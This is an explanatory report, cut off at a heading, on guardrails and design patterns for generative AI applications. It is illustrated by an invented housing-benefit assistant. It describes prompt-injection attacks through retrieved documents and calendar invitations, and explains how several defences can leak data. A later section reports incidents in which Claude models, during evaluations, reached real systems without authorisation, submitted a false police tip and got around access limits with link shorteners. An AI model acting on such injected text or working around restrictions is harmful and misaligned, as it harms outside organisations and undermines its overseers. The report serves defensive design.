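# Design patterns for safer and fairer generative AI applications, and the evidence that they work

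## Generative AI applications, design patterns and the harms they address

A generative AI application is a product that runs on a generative model, a system that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. In a chatbot, the model is usually a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. The company or public body behind the application also writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and other software, and adds guardrails, which are checks and constraints that act around the model while the application runs. Some guardrails screen text, some limit what the software can do, and some pass a case to a person. Similar arrangements recur across products, and software engineers document them as design patterns.

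Builders want these patterns to make applications safer and fairer. To be safe, an application should avoid helping people hurt others, misleading its users or taking damaging actions. To be fair, it should not serve, protect or judge some groups of people worse than others. A guardrail can improve safety while making the application less fair, or the reverse, and it can also do very little for either.

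### One request through an application

Suppose that a city runs an AI assistant that residents use to ask about housing-benefit rules, check their claims and report changes. It handles 100,000 conversations a month. Without safeguards, it would give a seriously harmful answer in 200 of them, or one in 500. The other 99,800 count as harmless, even if a few contain minor errors. The example is invented, and its details stay the same throughout the report.

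A tenant types that her adult son is moving back in and asks whether her benefit will fall. Before sending her message to the model, the application adds the developer's prewritten system instructions: answer only questions about housing benefit, use plain language, and never promise a payment. In *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model Based Systems*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call the component that assembles the prompt a prompt optimiser, and note that it often uses a template.

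Next the application looks for relevant documents, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Software has already converted each passage of the city's rules into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the tenant's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar lists and adds them to the prompt. The model then receives the instructions, the rules and the question as one long text. Markers separate the parts but don't guarantee that the model will treat them differently, so a hostile sentence inside a document can act as an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection.

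The model may output an answer or a request to use a tool, which is software that the application makes available to it. The housing assistant has one tool that looks up a claim and another that sends a change-of-circumstances form to the benefits office. The application runs the requested tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. A system that plans and carries out many such steps with little supervision is an agent.

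Finally, the application shows the tenant an answer and writes a log. Lu and colleagues consider the log essential because responsibility is spread across the system's owner, the model's provider and the suppliers of tools and documents. They want it to record the inputs and outputs of the model, the guardrails and the external tools. The city needs this record to work out whether a wrong answer came from an outdated rule, a bad lookup or the model itself.

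A safeguard can act at nearly every step. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 studies of guardrails for agents and sorts the guardrails by target and action. It identifies thirteen actions, from blocking to running a backup component. The table shows part of this scheme, with the housing assistant added.

| Point in the path | Some possible actions | In the housing assistant |
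|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Block, filter, flag, modify, defer | Remove a bank account number before the model receives it |
| Retrieved documents | Block, filter, flag, isolate | Drop a passage that contains another tenant's details |
| Intermediate results | Flag, evaluate, ask a person | Check a looked-up rent figure against the tenant's message |
| Tools | Block, retry, defer, ask a person | Hold a change form until a caseworker approves it |
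| Memory of earlier conversations | Block, filter, modify, isolate | Delete an old address that would distort a new answer |
| Final answer | Block, filter, modify, fall back, ask a person | Rewrite an answer that promises a payment |

Shamsujjoha and colleagues inferred some of these pairings and offer them as illustrations, so a gap in the scheme does not mean that a safeguard is impossible there. They use "filter" to mean the action of removing unwanted parts of a text. In most writing on the subject, a content filter is a component that scores a prompt or an answer against a policy, then allows the text, blocks it or escalates it to a further check. A content filter that is itself a language model is called a guard model.

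All of this happens after developers have trained the model. In training, they adjust its internal numbers, first so that it predicts text well and later so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. Shamsujjoha and colleagues separate this design-time work from runtime guardrails. The distinction matters because a city that rents a model from a supplier often cannot retrain it but can put a filter in front of it. It also helps in finding faults. A tenant who sees "I can't help with that" may have received a refusal, which the model itself produces, or a block, which comes from a separate filter. Fixing a mistaken refusal requires a different model or different instructions, whereas a mistaken block is fixed by changing the filter.

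The literature does not always distinguish between the two. Lu and colleagues, for example, call a component that filters out harmful tasks "prompt refusal". They also expect models to eventually absorb most of the components that now surround them. A safeguard inside the model would be harder for the application's builder to test or adjust separately.

### Design patterns and their catalogues

A design pattern describes a reusable solution to a problem that recurs in a given setting, along with the solution's benefits and drawbacks. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) follows the format software engineers have used for decades. Each entry states the context, problem, solution, benefits, drawbacks, related patterns and known uses. Listing the drawbacks makes this format more useful than a list of good practices, because builders can see a safeguard's disadvantages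 before adopting it.

The catalogue grew out of a smaller collection, *Responsible-AI-by-Design* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), which described fourteen patterns that a builder can put into the product itself. One is the "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on those in aircraft, which helps investigators reconstruct a failure. The listed drawback is privacy. The housing assistant's log, for example, would hold details of thousands of tenants' circumstances.

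For the full catalogue the researchers searched academic and industry sources up to July 2022 and drew on 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They sorted the patterns into three groups:

- Governance patterns concern the rules and bodies around a project, such as independent oversight or a risk committee.
- Process patterns concern how a team works, for example by writing acceptance tests for ethical requirements.
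- Product patterns are features of the running system and its supply chain. An "AI mode switcher", for instance, lets a person turn the AI component off or override it.

Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, counted 63 patterns: 24 for governance, 17 for process and 22 for products. They then listed the risks at each stage of developing a financial-services chatbot and recommended patterns to address them. At the planning stage, for example, a team might record that an Indigenous customer wants answers in English and in an Indigenous language, then turn that into a requirement that testers can check. The exercise shows that a team can match the patterns to the risks of a real kind of product, but not that customers fare better when a bank uses them.

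The search for the main catalogue closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many of the catalogue's examples come from self-driving vehicles. The product patterns in the 2023 list include a "fairness assessor" and a "discrimination mitigator" but no filter for prompts or answers. *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue* (Liu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) filled part of that gap with eighteen patterns for agents that run on large general-purpose models, including retrieval-augmented generation, human feedback on an agent's plans and "multimodal guardrails".

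The guardrail entry is typical of what a catalogue offers. The problem is that hostile inputs may influence the model, and the model may produce harmful output for users or other components. The solution is a layer between the model and everything else that checks messages in both directions and processes sensitive data before passing it on. The benefits are robustness, safety, compliance with laws and company standards, and adaptability to different models. Liu and colleagues list the drawbacks as the cost of collecting good data, the cost of computation and the difficulty of explaining the results. The known uses are products such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard. An engineer could start a design from this entry, but it lacks the figures they would most want, which are how much harmful output the layer stops and how much harmless text it stops by mistake.

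Shamsujjoha and colleagues moved from single patterns to layers of safeguards, using the Swiss cheese model from risk management. In this model, every safeguard has holes, but in different places, so one safeguard may catch what another misses. This is a reason to try layers, but how well the reasoning holds depends on whether the safeguards fail on different requests. The researchers left validation in operation outside the scope of their work.

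The other catalogues stop at a similar point. Lu and colleagues planned to test the effectiveness of the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* in industrial projects, and Liu and colleagues wrote that most of the benefits and drawbacks in their catalogue still need to be quantified. The online edition of the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, comes with a warning that a pattern may bring new risks and costs. Researchers at CSIRO's Data61 unit led all of these works, so agreement among them is weak confirmation. A "known use" is also limited evidence, since it shows only that somebody adopted a pattern, not what happened afterwards.

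### Safety harms and fairness harms

Measuring whether a pattern works requires defining what it should prevent. A useful starting point is the generative AI profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which defines twelve risks for organisations to use voluntarily. Its definitions have held up better than its judgements of likelihood, which are based on the models of 2024. The twelve risks include both harms to a user and much broader matters such as energy use and supply chains, so a shorter list of four safety harms and five fairness harms is better for judging safeguards in one application.

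Dangerous help is assistance that makes it easier to injure people or commit serious crimes. NIST puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a separate category from instructions for other violent or illegal acts. Harmful content, such as threats, hatred, sexual abuse imagery and encouragement of self-harm, does damage through what it expresses. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model give an answer its safeguards should prevent, and it can elicit either dangerous help or harmful content.

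Generative models sometimes state false information confidently, which NIST calls confabulation. NIST says this happens because the models reproduce the statistical patterns of their training data, which sometimes produces a true sentence and sometimes one that is only plausible. The housing assistant might invent a deadline, for example, and the harm arises when a tenant acts on it.

An application can take harmful actions only if it has tools. For example, an assistant that sends the wrong form can stop a payment even if everything it tells the tenant is correct. NIST has no separate category for harmful actions, but under information security it describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve. Researchers have used this method to steal data and run malicious code. Ordinary mistakes can do damage through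 the same tools, even without an attacker.

On fairness NIST groups several problems under "harmful bias or homogenization". They are worth separating, because a safeguard that reduces one may leave another untouched:

- Unequal refusal or blocking: the application turns away legitimate requests from some groups more often. A tenant who writes in dialect might find her question about eviction blocked as abusive.
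- Unequal protection: safeguards let more harmful material through for some groups, for instance in languages that a filter handles badly.
- Stereotyped output: the content demeans a group or leaves it out. NIST's examples include image generators that show too few women, people from racial minorities and disabled people when a user asks for doctors or judges.
- Unequal decisions: people in similar circumstances receive different recommendations or outcomes because of a characteristic such as race or sex. This would arise if the city let the assistant rank claims for fraud checks.
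- Worse service, or quality-of-service harm: the product works less well for some groups. NIST notes that language models may perform less well in languages other than English and in certain dialects.

Whether a gap between groups counts as a harm depends on the baseline. If the housing assistant answers well in English and poorly in Somali, Somali speakers get worse service than English speakers. But they may be no worse off than before the assistant existed, provided they can still telephone the office and do not rely on the assistant's mistakes. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about the right baseline, and its examples are cases where someone ends up worse off than with no AI system. The harm in such cases is unambiguous, but this is a narrow test for a public service. A city also has reason to care about the gap itself, so a careful evaluation would report both comparisons.

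Another of NIST's categories concerns the people who use or supervise these systems. It includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Automation bias usually does damage by letting other harms go unnoticed. For example, a caseworker might miss a false statement in a software-generated letter that they would have caught in a colleague's. NIST also lists emotional entanglement with a chatbot, which can hurt a user even when each message is harmless on its own.

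### Two kinds of error

Every safeguard that sorts requests, answers or actions can go wrong in two directions. It can stop something harmless or let something harmful through. The corresponding rates are

false alarm rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

miss rate = harmful items let through ÷ all harmful items

Many papers call the false alarm rate the false positive rate and the miss rate the false negative rate. These rates have different denominators, which in the housing example are 99,800 conversations for the false alarm rate and 200 for the miss rate. The false alarm rate is also different from the share of alarms that are false. Confusing it with that share can make a filter seem far more precise than it is when harmful requests are rare.

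A filter usually produces a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. If the city lowers the threshold, the filter catches more harmful answers but also stops more harmless ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. In the housing assistant, a filter that never acted would be right in 99.8% of conversations while catching no harmful answers.

Comparing the two rates across groups also measures part of the fairness list. If a filter has a higher false alarm rate for one group, it blocks a larger share of that group's legitimate requests, and if it has a higher miss rate, it gives that group less protection. Both rates are only as reliable as the labels that define which items are harmful, and people disagree about how to label insults, jokes and political speech.

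### What counts as evidence that a safeguard works

Many of these figures have been published, but their value as evidence varies widely. NIST called the science of AI measurement and safety "generally immature" in 2024. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research up to December 2025 and found many benchmarks for bias and toxic language but few for failures of whole systems that use tools. It also found that most evaluations were still static and limited to single tasks. Five kinds of evidence recur, and they can be ranked roughly from weakest to strongest by how well they support the claim that a safeguard protects people.

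1. A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled prompts or answers. It is cheap and repeatable, and it can yield both error rates. But its mix of items rarely resembles a real product's traffic, and developers can tune a filter to a public test.
2. In an adversarial test, people or programs try to defeat the safeguard. One success proves that a hole exists, while a failure to find one may only reflect a lack of time or skill. Such tests also reveal little about harmless requests that the safeguard stops.
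3. Measurement on live traffic covers real users and the real mix of requests. Its weak spot is the miss rate, because nobody notices most misses unless reviewers also check a sample of what the safeguard let through. A fall in harmful answers after a release may have other causes as well, such as a change in who uses the product.
4. A controlled trial assigns users, conversations or reviewers at random to versions with and without the safeguard, so that a difference in results can be put down to it. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* includes a relative of this method, A/B testing, among its patterns for deployment. Many trials still measure a stand-in, such as whether a participant spotted an error in a made-up case.
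5. Measured harm to users is evidence about what happened to people: money lost, care delayed, injury. It is the result that matters most and the one that researchers seldom obtain, and it is most convincing when a controlled trial supplies the comparison.

The order is a guide to how directly each method bears on harm, but a poor study high on the list can be worth less than a good one below it. The best method also depends on the question. A skilled adversarial test reveals more about whether a determined attacker can get past a filter than a month of ordinary traffic does. For the housing assistant, a benchmark could count wrong answers about deadlines within an afternoon. To learn whether a safeguard kept tenants from losing money, the city would have to offer it to some residents before others, then compare the two groups' benefit records months later.

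## Restricting what an application can say, read and do

Some safeguards are designed to detect misuse, while others remove the capability it depends on. If the housing assistant has no tool for sending email, nobody can get it to email a tenant's records to a stranger, and the city doesn't have to predict how an attacker would phrase the request. But the assistant also can't email a tenant a copy of her own claim.

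How well a restriction holds depends on what enforces it. A model may fail to follow a rule in its instructions. A second model that checks the first also makes mistakes, as any statistical filter does. But if ordinary software has no function for an action, or blocks it, the action does not happen, whatever text the model produces.

### Lists of permitted and forbidden requests

The easiest restriction to add is a sentence in the system instructions, such as the housing assistant's rule to answer only questions about housing benefit. Developers can change it in minutes. However, the model follows it only because of its training, which makes compliance likely but not certain. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes careful wording of instructions as a heuristic defence, which gives some protection but no guarantee.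 Instructions against biased answers have the same weakness.

A firmer approach is to write the scope as a list and have a separate component check each message against it. An allowlist names the kinds of request that the application accepts, and a blocklist names the kinds it rejects. If a tenant asks something that the list's writer never thought of, an allowlist blocks the question even if it is legitimate, and a blocklist lets it through even if it is harmful.

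*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of list for a system that Uber runs around its customer-facing agents. A guard model reads the list together with a message and outputs a single token, meaning allow or block. It checks the user's message before the agent acts, and the agent's answer before the user sees it. To draft the allowlist, a language model reads the agent's code, tools and instructions and infers the agent's purpose. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, recording decisions on live traffic without enforcing them, so developers can add legitimate requests that the draft missed. A person must approve each new version before it takes effect.

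For the comparison, the researchers built a benchmark around four agents, one each for office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The main test has 2,000 messages, of which 1,004 are harmless and 996 should be blocked. About half of the 996 are attacks, such as attempts to export data or to impersonate someone in authority. The rest are outside the agent's scope, though many would be acceptable if sent to a different agent. For example, the travel agent should accept a request to book a hotel, but the banking agent should block it.

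The guard model worked with five different briefs. In the baseline it received only a general description of the agent. Next it received an allowlist, then a version of that list that the researchers had reworded after studying its errors. The last two briefs were a blocklist alone and both kinds of list together. The detection rate is the share of the 996 turns that the guard model blocked, or one minus the miss rate. For the baseline:

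detection rate = 747 ÷ 996 = 75.0%

false alarm rate = 37 ÷ 1,004 = 3.7%

| Brief | Blocked, of 996 | Detection rate | Harmless turns blocked, of 1,004 | False alarm rate | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope turns caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 747 | 75.0% | 37 | 3.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| Allowlist | 897 | 90.1% | 37 | 3.7% | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Reworded allowlist | 949 | 95.3% | 36 | 3.6% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
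| Blocklist | 508 | 51.0% | 87 | 8.7% | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| Both lists | 976 | 98.0% | 82 | 8.2% | 99.2% | 96.8% |

Most of the allowlist's advantage comes from out-of-scope requests. The guard model recognised 92.6% of attacks from a general description, so a list could add little to attack detection. The blocklist caught only 14.5% of out-of-scope turns, since nobody can list every request that falls outside a banking agent's purpose. It also blocked more than twice as many harmless turns as the allowlist.

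Whether to add the blocklist to the allowlist is harder to judge. The combination stopped 27 more turns that deserved blocking than the reworded allowlist alone, and 46 more that did not. Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist isn't worth having, and the case against it is much stronger in a service where violations are rare. Suppose these rates carried over to the housing assistant, and all 200 of its seriously harmful answers came from requests of the kinds in the benchmark. Adding the blocklist would then stop about five more harmful conversations a month and block about 4,570 more harmless ones. Even the reworded allowlist alone would block about 3,580 harmless conversations.

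That assumption also makes scope lists look more effective than they are. An allowlist of subjects does not stop an application from inventing a deadline in reply to a legitimate question about housing benefit, because the reply is within scope.

The benchmark also favours the allowlist, because its labels are based on the same lists that the guardrail enforces. To check whether the rewording had merely been fitted to the benchmark, the researchers split the benchmark in two and used errors on the first half to improve the list. The original list was 92.4% accurate on the first half, and the new list was 96.0% accurate on the second. But templates generated about 400 of the 500 attacks, so the second half probably contained attacks very similar to those in the first.

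In a separate adversarial test, language models attacked the guardrail over several turns. The guardrail blocked more than 85% of attacks by the most capable attacker even when that attacker had the full text of the allowlist, and at least 90% in the other conditions. The attackers were weaker than these results suggest, because their safety training made them refuse to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks.

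The need for speed also limited the protection. Uber wanted most decisions within a tenth of a second, because users wait for every check. On another set of attacks, the model it chose let 15% through, compared with 7% for a larger model that was too slow. The smallest candidate was fast and blocked attacks fairly well, but it approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests.

Pal and colleagues report that the system had a false alarm rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in live use across Uber's agents, but they don't say how many cases these figures are based on. The system also rejected 2.1% of production traffic without classifying it, because the prompts were over a length limit. If most of those prompts were legitimate, they alone would exceed 1% of traffic, so the false alarm rate cannot include them. A similar limit in the housing assistant could block a tenant who pastes in a long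 tenancy agreement.

People also combine subjects in one message. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of the benchmark messages that joined a valid request to an out-of-scope or hostile one. Blocking the whole message makes sense if the added request is an attempt to steal data, but it would frustrate a tenant who asked about her benefit and a parking fine together and got no answer to either. The housing assistant could instead answer the benefit question and give her the parking office's number.

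### Answers and actions chosen from a fixed set

A city can restrict the assistant further by having it only select from answers that benefits officers have written. Because the model does not write the text that the tenant sees, it cannot invent a rule or insult her. It can still select the wrong answer, such as the one about lodgers when her adult son is moving in, and it has no suitable answer for a case that the officers did not foresee.

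Templates with blanks, such as "Your next review is on [date]", allow more variety. If ordinary software copies the date from the claim record, the model controls neither the wording nor the date. If the model supplies the date, it can invent one, and the official wording may make the mistake more convincing.

Fixed answers help with fairness because officers can translate and check each one before anybody relies on it. But the model still has to select the right answer to each question. If it does so less often for questions in Somali, Somali speakers will get a worse service even if the translations are good.

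The same approach works for actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an action-selector pattern, in which the model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions, such as fetching a link to a customer's last order. The result goes to the customer without passing back through the model, so text in the order record can't influence what the model does next. But the model also can't read the order and explain a delay.

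### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

Most agents are more useful if they can read what their tools return, but this exposes them to prompt injection, where the model treats hostile text as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the application, as long as the agent reads the text.

*Persona Guardrail* does not measure how well lists stop this. Its guardrail checks the user's message and the final answer but not the tool calls in between, and its tests excluded injected documents.

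Developers can train models to ignore such instructions or add a filter to detect them. Many of these defences perform very well on benchmarks of known attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve defences by adapting their methods to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of the twelve had been near zero.

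Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore design agents on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. This restriction makes the agent somewhat less capable of general tasks. Besides the action selector, they describe five patterns that apply this principle.

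The running example is an assistant that can read and write email and a calendar. An employee asks it to send today's schedule to a manager. If outsiders can send calendar invitations, some of the text in that calendar may come from an attacker.

With a fixed plan, the model decides on every step before it reads the calendar. Here the plan is to read today's entries, then send an email to the manager's address, with the body to be filled in later. Ordinary software runs those steps and no others. An instruction hidden in an invitation can't change the recipient, send a second email or delete a meeting, but it can change the body of the email. The manager might receive false meeting times, or a message that the employee would never have sent.

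A fixed plan also makes the agent less flexible. If today's entry only says that the schedule is in an attached file, the agent can't decide to open it. The plan doesn't protect against hostile text in the request itself, such as text the employee copied from a web page.

Using separate models for trusted and untrusted text keeps the calendar's contents away from the model that controls the tools. A "privileged" model receives the employee's request and calls tools, while a "quarantined" model reads the calendar and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label, such as "schedule", and the privileged model handles only the label. When it calls a tool to send "schedule" to the manager, the software inserts the text. The privileged model can continue planning after the quarantined one has read hostile text, because none of that text reaches it. But it can't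 detect a nonsensical schedule, and an attacker can still corrupt the email's contents.

Sometimes the privileged side needs information about the text. The software can then restrict the quarantined model's reply to a safe form, such as a number or a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version of this for large sets of documents, which they call map-reduce. To collect invoices, for example, an isolated model checks each file separately and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can still be wrongly included, but it can't change how the other files are treated. However, no model can compare the files at this stage, and any information that doesn't fit into a yes or no is lost.

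In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a short program before it sees any untrusted data. For the schedule, the program reads the calendar, passes the entries to an isolated model for formatting and sends the result to the manager. Unlike a simple list of steps, a program can include loops and conditions, and software can track where each piece of data came from. The program fixes the sequence of operations, and therefore the recipient, but again not the contents of the email. The agent also can no longer handle tasks that it can't specify in advance, such as "do whatever this message asks".

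Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who asks a sales chatbot for a quote on a car and adds text meant to get a large discount. The application turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request before the model writes the reply. In the schedule example, the application would keep the two planned steps and delete the employee's original wording. The deleted text can't influence the email, although it could already have influenced the plan. Deletion also removes useful details, such as a request for a friendly tone, unless the application stores them separately.

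### What a mechanised proof shows

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines the program with tags on data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and uses the tags to record what each value may be used for. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against a policy. It could, for example, refuse to put a value from a private file into an email to an outsider.

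Dongol examined CaMeL-style tags and several other defences with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The analysis compares two agents that have the same plan and the same software controls. The model in the first agent may follow hostile instructions, while the model in the second, the reference agent, never does. The first agent is "relatively secure" if it lets an attacker distinguish only secrets that the reference agent would also let them distinguish. This definition allows intended disclosures. For example, an assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who requests a meeting is secure by this definition even if a hostile email prompts it to do so, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information. The assistant is insecure if the email also extracts a password reset code.

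The main theorem concerns a "fence", a control that withdraws tools. Every fixed plan is relatively secure if, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call. The theorem applies when each injected instruction triggers one tool call and the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It also assumes that the model's decision about when to follow an instruction doesn't depend on a secret or on the controls' responses.

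The fence blocks too much in the schedule example. If the calendar accepts outsiders' invitations, reading it counts as an untrusted read, so the software would withdraw the email tool just before the agent needed it. This is not a failure under the definition, because the reference agent loses the tool too. As Dongol notes, even a control that denies every call meets the definition of relative security, so developers have to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

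The analysis gives proofs or counterexamples for 25 small agents. The verdicts below can depend heavily on the order of events and on exactly what a person approves.

| Control | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool only after the untrusted read | Leaks | An injected call can go out before the tool is gone |
| Limit the agent to one message, which it sends before the untrusted read | Secure against injected messages | The allowance is already spent |
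| Limit the agent to one message, which it means to send after the read | Leaks | An injected message can use the allowance first |
| Ask the user to approve the next use of the sending tool | Leaks | An injected message can use the approval |
| Ask the user to approve the exact message | Secure for content and order, but timing leaks | Only the approved text can go out, though sometimes early |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to follow it | Leaks unless the model respects the marking | Nothing outside the model enforces the rule |

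Results for CaMeL-style tags are mixed. In one example, a quarantined model answers questions using private notes, and the software refuses to send private values to an outsider. Dongol proved that this is secure whatever the quarantined model outputs, provided the attacker can't see refused requests. But the software also blocks the legitimate reply, because it also contains private data.

In a second example, the program checks the quarantined model's answer and sends either a 1 or a 0. Both numbers are public, so the tag check allows them, but the attacker can still learn something about the notes from which number arrives. Tags on data are therefore not enough when private data also determines which step runs next. The example represents CaMeL's normal mode, so it does not refute CaMeL as a whole. A strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that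 led to them. Dongol left that mode for future work.

The proofs cover only information leaks, so they don't rule out an injection that makes the agent file the wrong form without revealing anything. They also require the agent to have a plan before it reads untrusted text. The housing assistant has no such plan, because the model chooses its next step after each tool result. The city would have to redesign the assistant for the proofs to apply.

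### Tool permissions and approval

Other restrictions apply to any agent with tools, including the current housing assistant. The principle of least privilege, decades old in computer security, is to give each component only the authority its task requires. The city could let the lookup tool open only the logged-in tenant's claim, and have the application rather than the model supply the claim number. It could also give the form tool fields for reporting a change in the household but none for bank details. If a hostile document then led the model to try to open a neighbour's claim or redirect a payment, the tools would not do it.

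This also excludes some legitimate users. A woman who manages her elderly father's claim couldn't use the assistant to open it from her account. The city would need a way to record that she acts for him. Until it had one, the restriction would most disadvantage people who depend on relatives or carers.

Permissions that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Dongol's analysis includes an email-summarising agent that is secure if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages. With both tools it can leak secrets, because an email can instruct it to put a secret into a web address and fetch it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes controls that depend on what has happened earlier in a session. For example, an agent that has read confidential material may lose its usual permission to send anything outside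 the organisation.

Agents can also pass tasks to one another. In Tallam's design, each handover must reduce the receiving agent's authority. The software allows an agent only the unexpired permissions shared by everyone in the chain, starting with the person who made the request. A helper agent with broad access therefore can't use it on behalf of someone with less.

The application can ask a person to approve actions that are hard to undo. The housing assistant can look up a claim without approval because a lookup changes nothing. A change-of-circumstances form may reduce or stop a payment, so a caseworker must approve it first. Tallam also lists responses between allowing and denying an action. Software could defer the form until the tenant uploads evidence, correct one of its fields, or reverse it after submission. Reversal is a weak safeguard when the harm happens quickly. The office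 can restore a payment a week later, but by then the tenant may have missed her rent.

The caseworker should see the completed form, and the application should submit exactly that version. A general permission to "send a form" would repeat the mistake in the table above, where approval meant for one message lets an injected one through. Approval also takes time, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. They recommend confirmation for sensitive actions in addition to their patterns.

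Little evidence exists yet on how such permission systems affect a working agent. Tallam, of the company Kamiwaza, tested a reference implementation of the decision software. It reduced authority correctly in every trial, and each decision took only microseconds, which supports the claim that the rules can run fast enough. Tallam did not test the full design on a live agent benchmark, so we don't know what share of useful tasks it would obstruct.

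### When agents reach real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows what can happen when instructions state a limit that no technical barrier enforces. It describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error they were connected to the open internet.

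In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe incidents. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

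In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a police website on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). The model had been told to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. An open-ended task and a working form were enough to cause this without an attacker. Requiring a person to approve every submission to an outside website would have given someone the chance to stop the tip before it reached the police.

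PyTorchKR, a Korean developers' forum, summarises more of Anthropic's explanation in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Most of the incidents were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company thinks it might have avoided some of them by stating more clearly which sites and actions a task covered. It adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on classifiers to detect bad behaviour.

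These are a company's reports about its own models, and they don't give a rate for such actions. They are still useful for finding gaps in a design. The link-shortening cases, for example, suggest that a restriction on web addresses should apply to the page a link leads to as well as the address the model enters.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The Korean summary adds that access will stay off until the company has checked its security and monitoring. Without a connection, a model can't submit a false tip to anyone, but the evaluations become less realistic because a copy of a website may not reproduce everything the model would encounter on the real one. The city could make the same trade-off when testing the housing assistant by having it send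 forms to a copy of the benefits system, where a mistake can't stop anybody's payment.

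## Content filters for prompts and answers

Even with a narrow scope and limited tools, the housing assistant can give a harmful answer to a legitimate question. For example, it could advise the tenant to leave her adult son off her claim, and she might later have to repay the money with a penalty. Developers use content filters to catch answers like this.

### From a written policy to an action

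A filter starts with a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. Its rules must be specific enough to apply, such as "an answer must not encourage a tenant to hide a change in her income or household." "No bad advice" is too vague. The policy should also give examples of allowed and prohibited answers. Under this rule, for example, the assistant may explain what happens to people who hide a lodger, but not how to hide one.

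People then use the policy to label a few hundred or a few thousand conversations as harmful or harmless. It helps to have two people label the same conversations, because their disagreements show where the policy is unclear. Developers may train the filter on some of these conversations, but they need to set others aside to test it.

The classifier, the part of the filter that sorts texts, gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. A guard model produces this score through ordinary next-word prediction. It receives the conversation and has to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and software reads the probability the model gives each word. If "unsafe" gets 0.8 and "safe" gets 0.2, the score is 0.8.

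Software then compares the score with the threshold. Some services use a default threshold of 0.50, but *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) warns developers not to accept it without checking. In its hypothetical example, a model gives every bad case a score of 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two perfectly, while the default would miss every bad case.

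In the last step, the application can allow the text, block it, rewrite it or escalate it to a person. With two thresholds, it can treat doubtful cases differently from clear ones. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents, where plain code allows, blocks or escalates each action according to the probabilities that a model returns. Rewriting suits a fault in one sentence, such as a promised payment. The rewritten answer also needs checking, because the rewriting model can make new mistakes.

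A filter can check the prompt, the answer or both. A prompt filter runs before the model starts answering, so it has to predict whether the answer would cause harm. This is difficult because the model may refuse a hostile request but invent a deadline when answering a polite question. An answer filter checks the text the user would read, but the user may have to wait until the whole answer is complete. Either filter may also need the earlier messages, because a question like "Can I do that without telling them?" can't be judged on its own. Longer inputs slow the filter, and retrieved passages in the input can change its decision.

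### Four kinds of filter

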